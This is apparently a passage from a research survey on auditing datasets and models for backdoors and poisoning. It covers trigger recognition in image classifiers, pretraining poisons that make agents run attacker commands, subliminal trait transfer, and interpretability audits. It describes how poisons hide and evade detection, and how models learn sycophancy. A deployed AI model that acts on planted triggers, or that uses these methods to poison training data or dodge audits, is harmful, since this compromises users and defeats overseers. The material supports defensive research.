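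They then tested nine ways of synthesising pictures. Each method produced ten pictures per trigger, and 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods. With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger guessed at random, people recognised about 42% of the triggers. People who saw all the methods' pictures did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

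The most successful methods adjusted the internal values of an image generator instead of individual pixels, which keeps the patches closer to real objects. SNAFUE, which also did well, searched about 265,000 real image patches for ones that affected the network the same way a synthesised patch did. No method helped people identify the styles.

Casper and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on the questions, and it did worse than people. Newer models may well do better.

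An audit would usually be harder than this benchmark, because the researchers knew which class each trigger led to and people chose from a short list that always contained the answer. Casper and colleagues also point out that planted triggers tend to have an unusually strong effect on a model.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition based on the same benchmark. Entrants had to beat the 49% record and could also try to find four secret triggers, all objects in photographs. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks the four main entries.

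| Rank | Entry | What it produces | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RFLA-Gen2 | Patches from a retrained image generator | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | FEUD | Reconstructed trigger, captioned and redrawn by AI | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | TextCAVs | List of words | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | Prototype Generation | Pictures made by optimising pixels | 3 of 4 |

RFLA-Gen2 set a new record for human success. A fifth entrant used SNAFUE and found one of the secret triggers.

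The two entries that found all four triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) compared the backdoored model with a clean one. TextCAVs converts words into directions in the model's activations, so nobody has to collect pictures of each concept. It then lists the words to which the suspect model is much more sensitive than a clean ImageNet model. An auditor can copy this approach if a trusted model for the same classes exists, but there may be none for a dataset with new classes.

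Casper and colleagues conclude that existing methods can help people find every patch and object in the benchmark. Styles remained elusive.

### A trigger that works without looking familiar

People may not need to recognise the original trigger to tell that a model has a backdoor. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, give an analyst this procedure:

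1. Make the suspect classifier more robust without retraining it. For each picture, add random noise many times, clean up each copy with a denoising network, and take the most common answer.
2. Perturb some test pictures strongly to mislead this smoothed classifier. As with other robust models, the perturbations are easier for people to read.
3. Look for dense patches of unusual colour.
4. Crop one of these patches, or make a plain patch in its colour.
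5. Paste it onto other test pictures and count how often the original classifier switches to the suspected target class.

The table shows how often different patches worked on classifiers with five ImageNet classes. The automatic method models the range of patches that could set off the backdoor.

| Attack | Original trigger | Analyst's patch | Automatic method | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
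| Patch with false label | 72.60% | 89.20% | 43.60% | 11.02% |
| Hidden trigger | 74.55% | 82.30% | 50.29% | 14.32% |
| Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor | 58.95% | 67.90% | 40.05% | 18.02% |

The last two attacks are feature-only, the type that Zeng and colleagues' labellers mostly missed. Examining the trained model can therefore reveal a backdoor that a person would probably not find in the data.

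Sun and colleagues also ran a small study in which 15 people with a computing background each judged 50 classifiers as poisoned or clean. The five who used the full procedure were right 89% of the time. Another five, who used perturbations of the original classifier without the smoothing, were right 68% of the time. The last five saw heat maps of clean pictures and were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Patches made by the first group worked 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% of the time on clean ones.

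The analyst's patches often looked quite different from the original trigger. They showed that the model had a backdoor, but an auditor could not find the poisons by searching the dataset for matching pictures and would still need a ranking method.

### Reconstruction without a human reader

A computer can also do the search and the test. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years testing ways to detect backdoors in finished models without access to the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger.

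Clean models also have patches that fool them, which complicates the test. In models that locate objects in a scene, such patches can succeed more than half the time, while a reconstructed version of a real trigger often succeeds only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN, a detector built for these models, therefore also considers the model's confidence in each answer. In one test of 594 models, it classified 94% correctly, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification. It took a few hundred seconds per model, while several older detectors needed about 50 hours because they had to try so many combinations of classes and positions.

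For language models, a method called BAIT reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It adds each possible first token after many ordinary prompts and checks whether the model confidently continues with the same text. Across 125 models, its scores ranked a backdoored model above a clean one about 98% of the time. The backdoors in this test produced fixed text. Reese and colleagues still regard large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because an abstract idea or the context of a conversation can act as a trigger.

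Attackers can adapt too. Researchers in the same programme designed GRASP, an addition to existing attacks that prevents defenders from using gradients to reconstruct the trigger, while keeping the backdoor working.

### Patches are easier to recognise than diffuse changes

People did best when the signal was compact and had a name or a distinctive colour, such as a tag, a star or a fork. They did badly with the blur and the styles, which change a large part of the picture. Sun and colleagues saw the same limit. When the trigger was a square of random noise, the colours in the perturbed pictures no longer revealed it. When the trigger was black and white and the pictures showed pandas, no suspicious patches stood out, though the researchers still built working triggers from much stronger perturbations. They left out backdoors that use photo filters because their procedure only makes patches.

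These tools therefore share part of the eye's weakness. If a person can't make out a faint pattern in a poisoned picture, an accurate image of that pattern may mean nothing to them either. Heat maps have a further drawback, which *TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also describes. They show which part of a picture a model relies on but give little idea of what it responds to there. For a picture of a hen perturbed towards "ostrich", a heat map might highlight the hen, which is the part a person would expect a good classifier to use.

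None of these studies asked people to find an ordinary 8/255 availability poison through explanations of the trained model. Casper and colleagues chose visible triggers because they were testing tools meant for people, and they refer readers to other benchmarks for patterns that people can't interpret. Success with fork and emoji triggers is therefore weak evidence that explanations would help people find faint perturbations.

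### Clear pictures that mislead

Making an explanation easier to read can make it less accurate. FEUD, the runner-up in the competition, reconstructs a rough trigger, has one AI model describe it in words, and has another redraw it to look more like a real photograph. This helps if the description is right. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), the caption for the fork trigger mentions a fork on a plate, but the one for the apple reads "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands". FEUD's guess for the secret carrot was a basket. An auditor who trusted that guess would search the dataset for baskets and find nothing wrong.

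Prototype Generation avoids strong assumptions about what a picture should look like, even though this makes its pictures less recognisable. Such assumptions could add sensible-looking details that the model never learned.

Gorgun (2025), in *VITAL*, found high-resolution versions of one kind of synthesised picture easier to read, but tests did not confirm this impression. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that any simplification that makes a model easier to understand also makes the explanation less faithful to what the model computes.

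Casper and colleagues warn that even when a synthesised patch clearly looks like a strawberry, the model may be responding to a hidden pattern in the patch's pixels, of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues studied. An auditor can check by pasting photographs of real strawberries into trusted pictures. If the model's answers change, the strawberry itself is probably a trigger. If only the synthesised patch changes them, the auditor has found a weakness in the model but does not yet know what to look for in the data.

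## Text data: poisons that read as normal and signals that cannot be read

A person can see every word and number in a text dataset, so an attacker can't hide a change by making it faint. Poisoned text can still pass inspection because it may make sense and resemble thousands of ordinary documents, or it may be something like a list of numbers whose relevant pattern means nothing to a reader.

### Ordinary documents that plant a backdoor

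Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Later training on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that runs commands and uses other software. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive later training on clean data.

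The team, which included researchers at Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic, trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then trained each model on clean data to work as an agent. The backdoor makes the agent issue a command that lets the attacker run any program on the user's computer. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which could easily appear in a user's own request. The other was a string of rare characters that the attacker has to put in something the agent will read.

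| Model size (parameters) | Attack success, ordinary file path | Attack success, rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issues the command in at least one of 32 attempts. An average success rate of about 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7%, since 1 − 0.92³² is about 0.93. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success.

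The later training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. With the file path as the trigger, the largest model's figure was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. Their average score on standard tests was also within a point of the clean model's, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the attack.

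The poisons that worked best were pieces of ordinary technical prose, which were also the hardest to spot. When the poisons were written as sample conversations, which a filter could pick out by their format, success on the largest model fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. A reader could say what each piece of prose is about, but would have little reason to predict that a model trained on it would act on it years later in someone else's software.

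### A few hundred documents among millions

An attacker may need far less than 0.1% of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the pretraining text, aiming to make the models write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, by more than 50.

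With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisons mattered much more than their share of the data when they poisoned later training to make a model comply with harmful requests.

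Banerjee and Aarne's calculation about automatic filters is based on this finding. Souly and colleagues put the 250 documents at about 420,000 tokens, not 287,000. The higher figure would raise the amount an attacker has to insert by nearly half, but it would still be a tiny share of the training set.

Each of these poisons contains a long stretch of gibberish, so a person who opened one would probably notice, but the dataset is so large that few people ever would open one. If poisoned and clean documents were equally long, an inspector would have to read about 1.9 million documents from the largest model's training text for a 95% chance of finding even one poison. At a minute per document and 2,000 hours a year, that would take about 16 years.

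Other attacks may need more than 250 documents. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues measured it during pretraining, before any later stage could weaken it. Further training on clean text gradually weakened another of their backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German. When Hu and colleagues reduced their poison to 2,500 documents, the rare characters triggered the command for only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts each. That figure comes from a single training run.

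### A preference that passes through lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described a way for training data to change a model without containing anything relevant to read. They called it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. The main experiment has four steps:

1. Take a language model and give it a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request, telling it that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
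2. Ask the teacher to continue thousands of short number sequences. A typical answer is "654, 823, 571, 298, 436".
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Train a second copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls. This is the student.

When someone asks the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "owl". *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that students also mention the animal when asked for something unrelated, such as a short story. Other experiments have passed traits through computer code and written reasoning. Some have passed on harmful tendencies, though *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) describes that effect as modest and diffuse.

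Cloud and colleagues could not find the trait in the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that they asked other language models to judge the data and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait without training. None of the methods identified it. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers cannot tell which trait they came from better than chance. People are usually said to do no better, and Morgulis and Hewitt describe the data as innocuous to human observers too, but that description does not measure how often people miss the trait.

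Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filtering had left in some meaningful references to the trait. That is hard to rule out entirely, even when the data consists of numbers. Hadley and Gultepe point out that a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. But shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the effect, even though any extra nines would still be there.

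The objection is stronger for ordinary prose. In an experiment known as phantom transfer, a teacher model that favors, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday requests. A filter then removes any answer that refers to the country, aided by a language model that has been told what to look for. A student model trained on the remaining answers still acquires the preference, even when it is a different model from the teacher. Yet later work found subtle traces of the preference in these answers that people and language models could often identify by reading them. Filtered text may therefore still contain signs of poisoning that a careful reader could identify.

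### Why the starting weights matter

Subliminal learning works best when the teacher and student start as the same model, with the same weights (parameters). Cloud and colleagues helped explain this by proving that if the two start from the same or nearly the same weights, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the outputs are about.

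A simplified version of the argument fits on one line. Let d be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A gradient step that reduces this difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJd, and its agreement with the teacher's change is

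d · (JᵀJd) = ‖Jd‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step points at least partly in the teacher's direction unless Jd is zero.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the teacher's trait came from raising both by 1. On some unrelated input, the output rises by 1 for each unit of the first parameter and falls by 0.5 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 0.5 higher than the student's. Training the student to match that output moves its parameters in the direction (0.5, −0.25). The second parameter moves away from the teacher's value, but the dot product with the teacher's change is still positive, at 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If the student had started from different weights, its outputs would respond differently to its parameters, so the two Js would differ and the dot product might not be positive.

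The theorem covers one small training step, while real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) interprets it as describing what happens near the shared starting point, without guaranteeing where long training ends up. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens over many steps, using a small network for recognising handwritten digits and repeating the experiment 100 times. The network had one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on digits, then trained the student to copy only the teacher's three extra outputs on pictures of random noise.

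The student never saw a digit or a label, but it classified 55.28% of test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% by chance. Its steps aligned with the direction that improves digit recognition 78% of the time, though the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed just that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student still copied the extra outputs as well as before. A very weak but persistent alignment was therefore enough to transfer the skill. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces this alignment to the layers that all the outputs share, and explains that random noise works better here than real pictures because it activates more of those layers.

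### Disputed causes in language models

The theorem does not explain what the student of an owl-loving teacher learns from the numbers. One early proposal was that some words and numbers are entangled, so that making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write "087". In later experiments, the trait still passed to the student when the training data left out the entangled numbers, and most of the signal was in the few places where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Several papers from 2026 look for the carrier, the part of the model or signal whose removal stops the trait from passing on.

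Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the carrier is a steering vector, a direction that pushes a model's output towards a trait when added to its activations. They calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference between the teacher's activations with an instruction such as "You love cats" and with a neutral one. They found that the shift in the student's activations from training closely matched this vector.

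Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the trait, so something else may also contribute. The account also predicted which of 16 animal preferences would transfer. Preferences for the four animals whose vectors could not change the original model's answers (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) did not transfer.

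Hadley and Gultepe looked for the same effect in two other models and only partly found it. When they gave the teacher its preference by adding a steering vector, the student's activations shifted along that vector. When they used an instruction instead, as in the original experiment, they found no matching shift, even though the student picked up the preference at least as well. The two teams used different models and measured the shift at different points in the text, which may explain the different results.

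Hadley and Gultepe's own proposal is about how the preference gets into the numbers. Adding random noise to the model's weights should reduce the transfer if it depends on meaningful associations, like the cat's nine lives, because noise would weaken them. Noise should increase the transfer if it depends on accidental connections in the weights, because noise would add more of them. They added the same noise to the teacher and the student, and transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in the other. They don't take this as proof that noise is the only cause. The result is compatible with a steering vector, since adding a meaningful direction to the activations can have meaningless side effects on numbers, which would differ from one model to another.

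Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed the effect to the training method. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a model, that is, to train it further for some purpose. It leaves each original matrix of weights W₀ fixed and learns a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and α sets its size. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million weights, but a rank-8 correction needs only 16,000 numbers. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, fell at higher ranks, and vanished when they trained all the weights directly.

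Feng and colleagues replied that the rise at low ranks came from the training settings. Lower ranks need a higher learning rate, meaning larger steps. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, students picked up the teacher's preferences at every rank, most strongly at the lowest. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights directly could also transfer the preference, but needed vastly more data. Feng and colleagues report each setup at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so 87% is possible but is not what a developer should expect.

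Other results also suggest that the effect is not an artifact of LoRA. Morgulis and Hewitt transferred preferences from a teacher with a steering vector while training all the student's weights. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the gain in the probability of the teacher's trait hardly fell between rank 8 and rank 256. Still, LoRA clearly strengthens the effect, perhaps because any constraint on training favours simple changes. Feng and colleagues also got strong transfer at high ranks when they penalised large corrections. This is a problem for developers, who might expect such constraints to keep a model closer to its original behaviour.

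Nief and colleagues also found that, regardless of rank, the preference often showed only when the system prompt in the test matched the one in training. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the prompt it had trained with, and 12.9% of the time with no prompt. Someone who tested it with the wrong prompt could conclude that it had picked up almost none of the preference.

### Labels and scores as the channel

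A biased model can influence a student without writing any of its training text. Developers often have one model judge another's answers, then train the second model to produce more answers like those the judge favoured. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write five lists of numbers for each request. For each list, they calculated how much more likely the judge would be to write it when told to love cats than when given a neutral instruction. They labelled the highest-scoring list "preferred" and the lowest-scoring "rejected", and trained the student on those pairs.

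The student's preference for cats rose, and reversing the labels made it fall. The gap between the two students was about twice as large as the change produced by a cat-loving teacher's own numbers. Results were weaker for pandas than for cats and lions. The paper describes the channel as one bit per comparison, but the judge's scores also determine which two of the five lists to compare. There are 20 ways to pick a winner and a loser, so each request can convey up to 4.3 bits. The method also needs the judge's internal probabilities, and Magistrali and colleagues did only preliminary tests with judges that state their choices in words.

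Even selecting from existing data can pass on a trait. In logit-linear selection, someone takes a dataset of preferred and rejected answers and keeps the pairs that an instruction such as "You love owls" would best explain. An auditor could confirm that every remaining pair was authentic and still miss the bias, because it lies in the choice of pairs.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a common form of training in which a student model writes several answers, a judge scores each one, and the student becomes more likely to write the higher-scoring ones. The answers were lists of invented words or numbers. Each student was paired with another that started from the same weights but learned from a judge with a different favourite animal, so any difference between the two students had to come from the judges' preferences.

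Across 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, 17 showed clear transfer, six of them with numbers only. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7% and often leaving the student's choices unchanged. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the scores on which the two judges differed, the transfer disappeared. They detected no transfer with judges from another model family. Analysis could sometimes pick up the signal. Judges tended to favour invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal.

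### How this compares with image perturbations

Morgulis and Hewitt call the relabeling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network learned to recognise dogs from perturbed pictures of deer, the clearest precursor of subliminal learning. In both cases, one model leaves a pattern in the data that helps to predict the training targets, and a second model learns the pattern because doing so lowers the loss. People see only a deer or a list of numbers. Neither kind of data needs to contain a mistake that an inspector could correct.

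The perturbations on the deer images taught a network something that holds for ordinary photographs of dogs, but the numbers from the teacher model that preferred owls contain no comparable information about owls. They carry information about the teacher, which only a model with similar weights can readily pick up.

This makes subliminal signals more like the perturbations that Nakkiran designed to exploit the quirks of a single network. A new network learned almost nothing from those perturbations, whereas the student in subliminal learning has the same quirks as the teacher. A related model isn't strictly necessary, since Feng and colleagues found some weak transfer between different base models. Even so, a test for subliminal signals is most likely to work if it uses the model that the developer intends to train, while tests for standard image perturbations can usually use other networks.

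## Interpretability tools for auditing text datasets

A language model turns text into numbers called activations, which can reflect patterns a reader would miss. Interpretability tools translate some of these activations into words or measurements. An auditor can use them to study how a model responds to a dataset before training on it, or to compare the model before and after training. The methods differ in how much auditors must already know about the trait they are looking for.

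### Labelling what a text activates

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The first turns a list of activations x into a much longer list a, and the second tries to rebuild x from a:

a = σ(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂a + b₂

The autoencoder learns W and b, while σ is a simple fixed function. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises using many entries of the vector a at once. Each entry, called a feature, therefore tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs.

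Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use these features to describe datasets:

1. Run every document through a "reader" model, here Llama 3.3 70B, and pass the activations from one layer to an autoencoder with 65,536 features.
2. Label each feature by showing a language model ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't, and asking what the first ten have in common.
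3. For each document, record the highest value each feature reaches on any token.
4. Compare how often features occur in two datasets, or look for unrelated features that tend to occur in the same documents.

To find such pairs, they use a score based on how often features i and j occur separately and together:

log[ p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j)) ] / −log p(i, j)

The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose both features occur in the same 10 of 1,000 documents and in no others. The probability of each feature, and of both together, is 0.01, so the score is log 100 / log 100 = 1, and even a pattern this rare can reach the top of the list.

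Jiang and colleagues tested this by hiding ten texts among 990 others. The ten included Croatian text with many emojis, baseball rules written in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The method found these combinations. A language model that read the documents directly found them in only some shuffled versions of the dataset.

The researchers also found a pattern they had not planted. In 10,000 examples used to train the assistant Tulu-3, features for maths and lists in the questions tended to appear with a feature for "hope" in the answers. The cause was the phrase "I hope it is correct", which the dataset's makers had requested as a formatting rule for maths answers. Tulu-3 learned the phrase and also used it on some coding problems that had several parts and a character in them. Someone reading the dataset might have noticed the phrase but would have had little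 reason to predict that the model would use it on coding problems too.

A person still has to review the top pairs and decide which matter. The autoencoder also limits what the auditor can find. Only 61,521 of its features had labels, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire, which made the autoencoder, had removed many harmful features. If so, an auditor searching for harmful content could miss it.

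### Measuring a suspected trait

An auditor who suspects a particular trait can look for it directly. Hadley and Gultepe computed a direction for each of 55 animals. They gave a model prompts such as "Tell me about cats", recorded its activations h, and subtracted the average over all the animals:

v(cat) = h(cat) − average of h over all 55 animals

Directions for character traits are often called persona vectors. The score of a training example is the projection of its activations h onto the persona vector v, h · v / ‖v‖. A high score means the example activates the model in a similar way to text that expresses the trait.

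This should help with text that hints at the trait, but it failed on the standard test of subliminal learning, which uses lists of numbers from teacher models with a favourite animal. Hadley and Gultepe compared the average activations for 512 such lists with those for 512 ordinary lists. The difference between the averages had no visible relation to the activation direction for the animal.

Gradients worked better. Activations reflect how the model represents a text, while the gradient shows how they would have to change for the model to predict the text more accurately. In August 2026, Hadley and Gultepe reported that the average gradient on a teacher's numbers correlated with the steering vector that had given the teacher its preference for an animal. Adding this gradient to the activations of Gemma, one of their two models, moderately increased Gemma's preference for that animal.

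The correlation was weaker in Llama, the other model, and disappeared in both models when the teacher got its preference from an instruction, as in the original subliminal learning experiment. Hadley and Gultepe say they would probably not have identified the signals without the correct vectors to compare against.

### Predicting behaviour before training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to simulate the effect of training without doing any. They run each training example through the original model and record the activations at its last token. They average these over the dataset to get h̄ for each layer, then ask the model test questions while adding a multiple of h̄ to its activations a:

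new a = a + α · h̄

The number α sets the strength of the simulation. The share of answers that name pandas, for example, is the predicted preference for pandas after training. Wang and colleagues tested this on data that people and language models had filtered to remove references to the preferred subject. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Preference in the data | Before training | Predicted | After training |
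|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The third is in the right direction but much too small, and the fourth is in the wrong direction. Training on an ordinary comparison dataset also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so the drop probably had little to do with the hidden preference.

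Wang and colleagues also gave these predictions an advantage by trying values of α from 0 to 8 and reporting the best result. In one test with four examples from the Reagan data, the prediction was 17.6% at α = 2 and 0% at α = 3, where the added activations had made the model's output incoherent. An auditor who doesn't know the true answer has no obvious way to choose α.

The auditor must also ask about the right subject, since a question about favourite animals won't reveal a preference for Reagan. All the examples in each dataset came from a biased source, and Wang and colleagues expect mixed data to be harder to audit. The method took about 7 minutes for the panda data, and training took 42. An auditor could train and test a model on a dataset this small, but the time saved would matter more for a large one.

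### Comparing a model before and after training

Auditors can make a more direct comparison by training a model on the suspect data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 random web texts before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted the earlier activations from the later ones and averaged the differences for each of the first five tokens. The differences contained clues to the training data, even though the web texts were unrelated to it.

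Researchers read the differences in two ways. They inserted a difference into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word and recorded which words came out, or they added it to the model's activations during a conversation. In a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the first method produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the second, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about cats.

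Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent without any hint of what the models had learned. The 33 models included some trained on false facts, some trained on bad advice, and some trained to hide a secret word. After at most five exchanges with each model, the agent identified the broad training objective for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

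The method's success depends on narrow training data. If every example shares a theme, a model can lower its loss by keeping that theme slightly active even on unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues mixed false-fact documents with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents no longer scored high enough to count as successful. General training as a chat assistant also left little or no trace. An auditor can therefore expect the method to work better on a small specialised dataset than on a large mixed one with a few poisoned examples.

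### Coverage: checking the first training step

In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) studied whether an auditor can predict, before the student model is trained, if a hidden trait will transfer to it. The answer depended on which part of the model or signal carried the trait.

The first experiments used the same digit-recognition setup as Kitkana and Arora's, in which the student trains only on random noise. The carrier there is the body of the network, meaning every layer except the output layer. Madl's coverage score compares two directions in the body's parameters:

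coverage = cos(d₀, u) = (d₀ · u) / (‖d₀‖ ‖u‖)

Here d₀ is the student's first update, and u is the teacher's displacement, the total change in its parameters when it learned the trait. A score of 1 means the student's first update points in exactly the same direction as u, and 0 means the two directions are unrelated.

In the earlier two-parameter example, the teacher's displacement of (1, 1) and the student's first update of (0.5, −0.25) had a dot product of 0.25:

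- The lengths are √2 ≈ 1.414 and √(0.25 + 0.0625) ≈ 0.559.
- Coverage is 0.25 / (1.414 × 0.559) ≈ 0.32.

Doubling the student's update would leave the score unchanged, because coverage ignores the size of the step.

Madl varied the random noise in 54 ways and compared coverage with how well each student later recognised digits. The rank correlation was about 0.95, where 1 would mean that coverage ranked the students perfectly. The length of the first update predicted performance poorly, with a correlation of −0.36.

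Madl also predicted the results for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them. The predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points. One kind contained only fine detail, and Madl had expected little transfer from it because digits are smooth shapes. But its coverage was 0.056, which is high for a network with over 250,000 parameters. That coverage implied an accuracy of 81.5%, and the student reached 82.5%.

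Coverage identified every harmful case when used to predict whether digit accuracy would exceed 30%, with a false alarm rate of 20%. But this score requires the teacher's parameters from before and after the teacher learned the trait, so an auditor who has only the text, or access to the teacher through a website, cannot calculate it.

### Traits carried by the output vocabulary

Coverage failed when Madl studied language models that preferred a single token. The last layer of a language model holds a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies its final activations by that token's list and adds up the results. Related tokens have similar lists, so training that raises the scores of "eight" and "nine" tends to raise the score of "seven" too.

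In one experiment, the teacher strongly favoured "seven". The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every token except "seven", yet its probability for "seven" rose from less than 0.01% to about 50%. Also leaving out the 100 most similar tokens reduced this to 3%, while leaving out 100 unrelated tokens of similar frequency made no difference. Madl also removed the preference by editing the list for "seven" so that it no longer overlapped with its neighbours' lists.

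Separately trained models develop similar relations between tokens, so this kind of transfer doesn't require a shared starting point. Madl trained a student from a different version of the teacher's base model. Coverage was 0.07, compared with 0.29 for a student with the same starting point, but the preference transferred at least as strongly. A low coverage score therefore doesn't show that a dataset is safe.

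In a test of 50 traits in a Qwen model, coverage was no better than chance at predicting which traits transferred. At a false alarm rate of 20%, it missed 70% of the traits that transferred. In a Pythia model, coverage correlated with transfer, but changing the student's starting point changed the coverage score but not the transfer.

Filtering out a word is therefore not enough to block a preference for it. When Madl left ten brand names out of training in the same way, students still gave them an average probability of 40%. But the effect was much smaller in a repeat of the usual experiment with lists of numbers, at about 1.7% for a favoured digit, and Madl does not present the vocabulary as the main carrier there.

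These traits are easier to find after training. Madl scanned the trained student for the token whose probability had risen most relative to 30 students trained without a trait. The scan ranked a student with a trait above a clean one 99.9% of the time. The false alarm rate was 6.7% at a threshold meant to give 5%. An auditor has to train the clean students for comparison, and the scan is useful only if a single token reveals the trait.

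### A sycophantic student that evaded four audits

Sycophancy has no such token. Madl trained a teacher to agree with a user's factual claims whether or not they were true, then trained students on its outputs with words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" left out. The students' agreement with false claims still rose 63% as much as the teacher's had. Also leaving out similar words lowered this only to 59%, so most of the effect did not come from these words.

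To find which part of the student model carried the sycophancy, Madl swapped parts between the student and the original model. The student's body with the original's output layer kept all of the sycophancy, while the original's body with the student's output layer showed almost none.

Coverage might then seem suitable again, but it was only about 0.06 and hardly varied between sets of training data. It was one of four kinds of audit that failed on behaviours carried by the body:

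- **Coverage before training** was slightly positive, but no threshold could separate safe data from unsafe data.
- **The token scan** flagged the student as unusual without revealing why. Editing the tokens it flagged left the sycophancy unchanged.
- **Active probing** also failed. Storing the student's weights less precisely during training nearly removes a vocabulary trait, so Madl compared students trained with high and low precision. The sycophantic student changed less than clean ones did.
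- **Blocking without knowing the trait** meant making the tokens' lists less alike. This ruined the model's text before it removed even a single-token preference, and sycophancy hardly depends on those lists.

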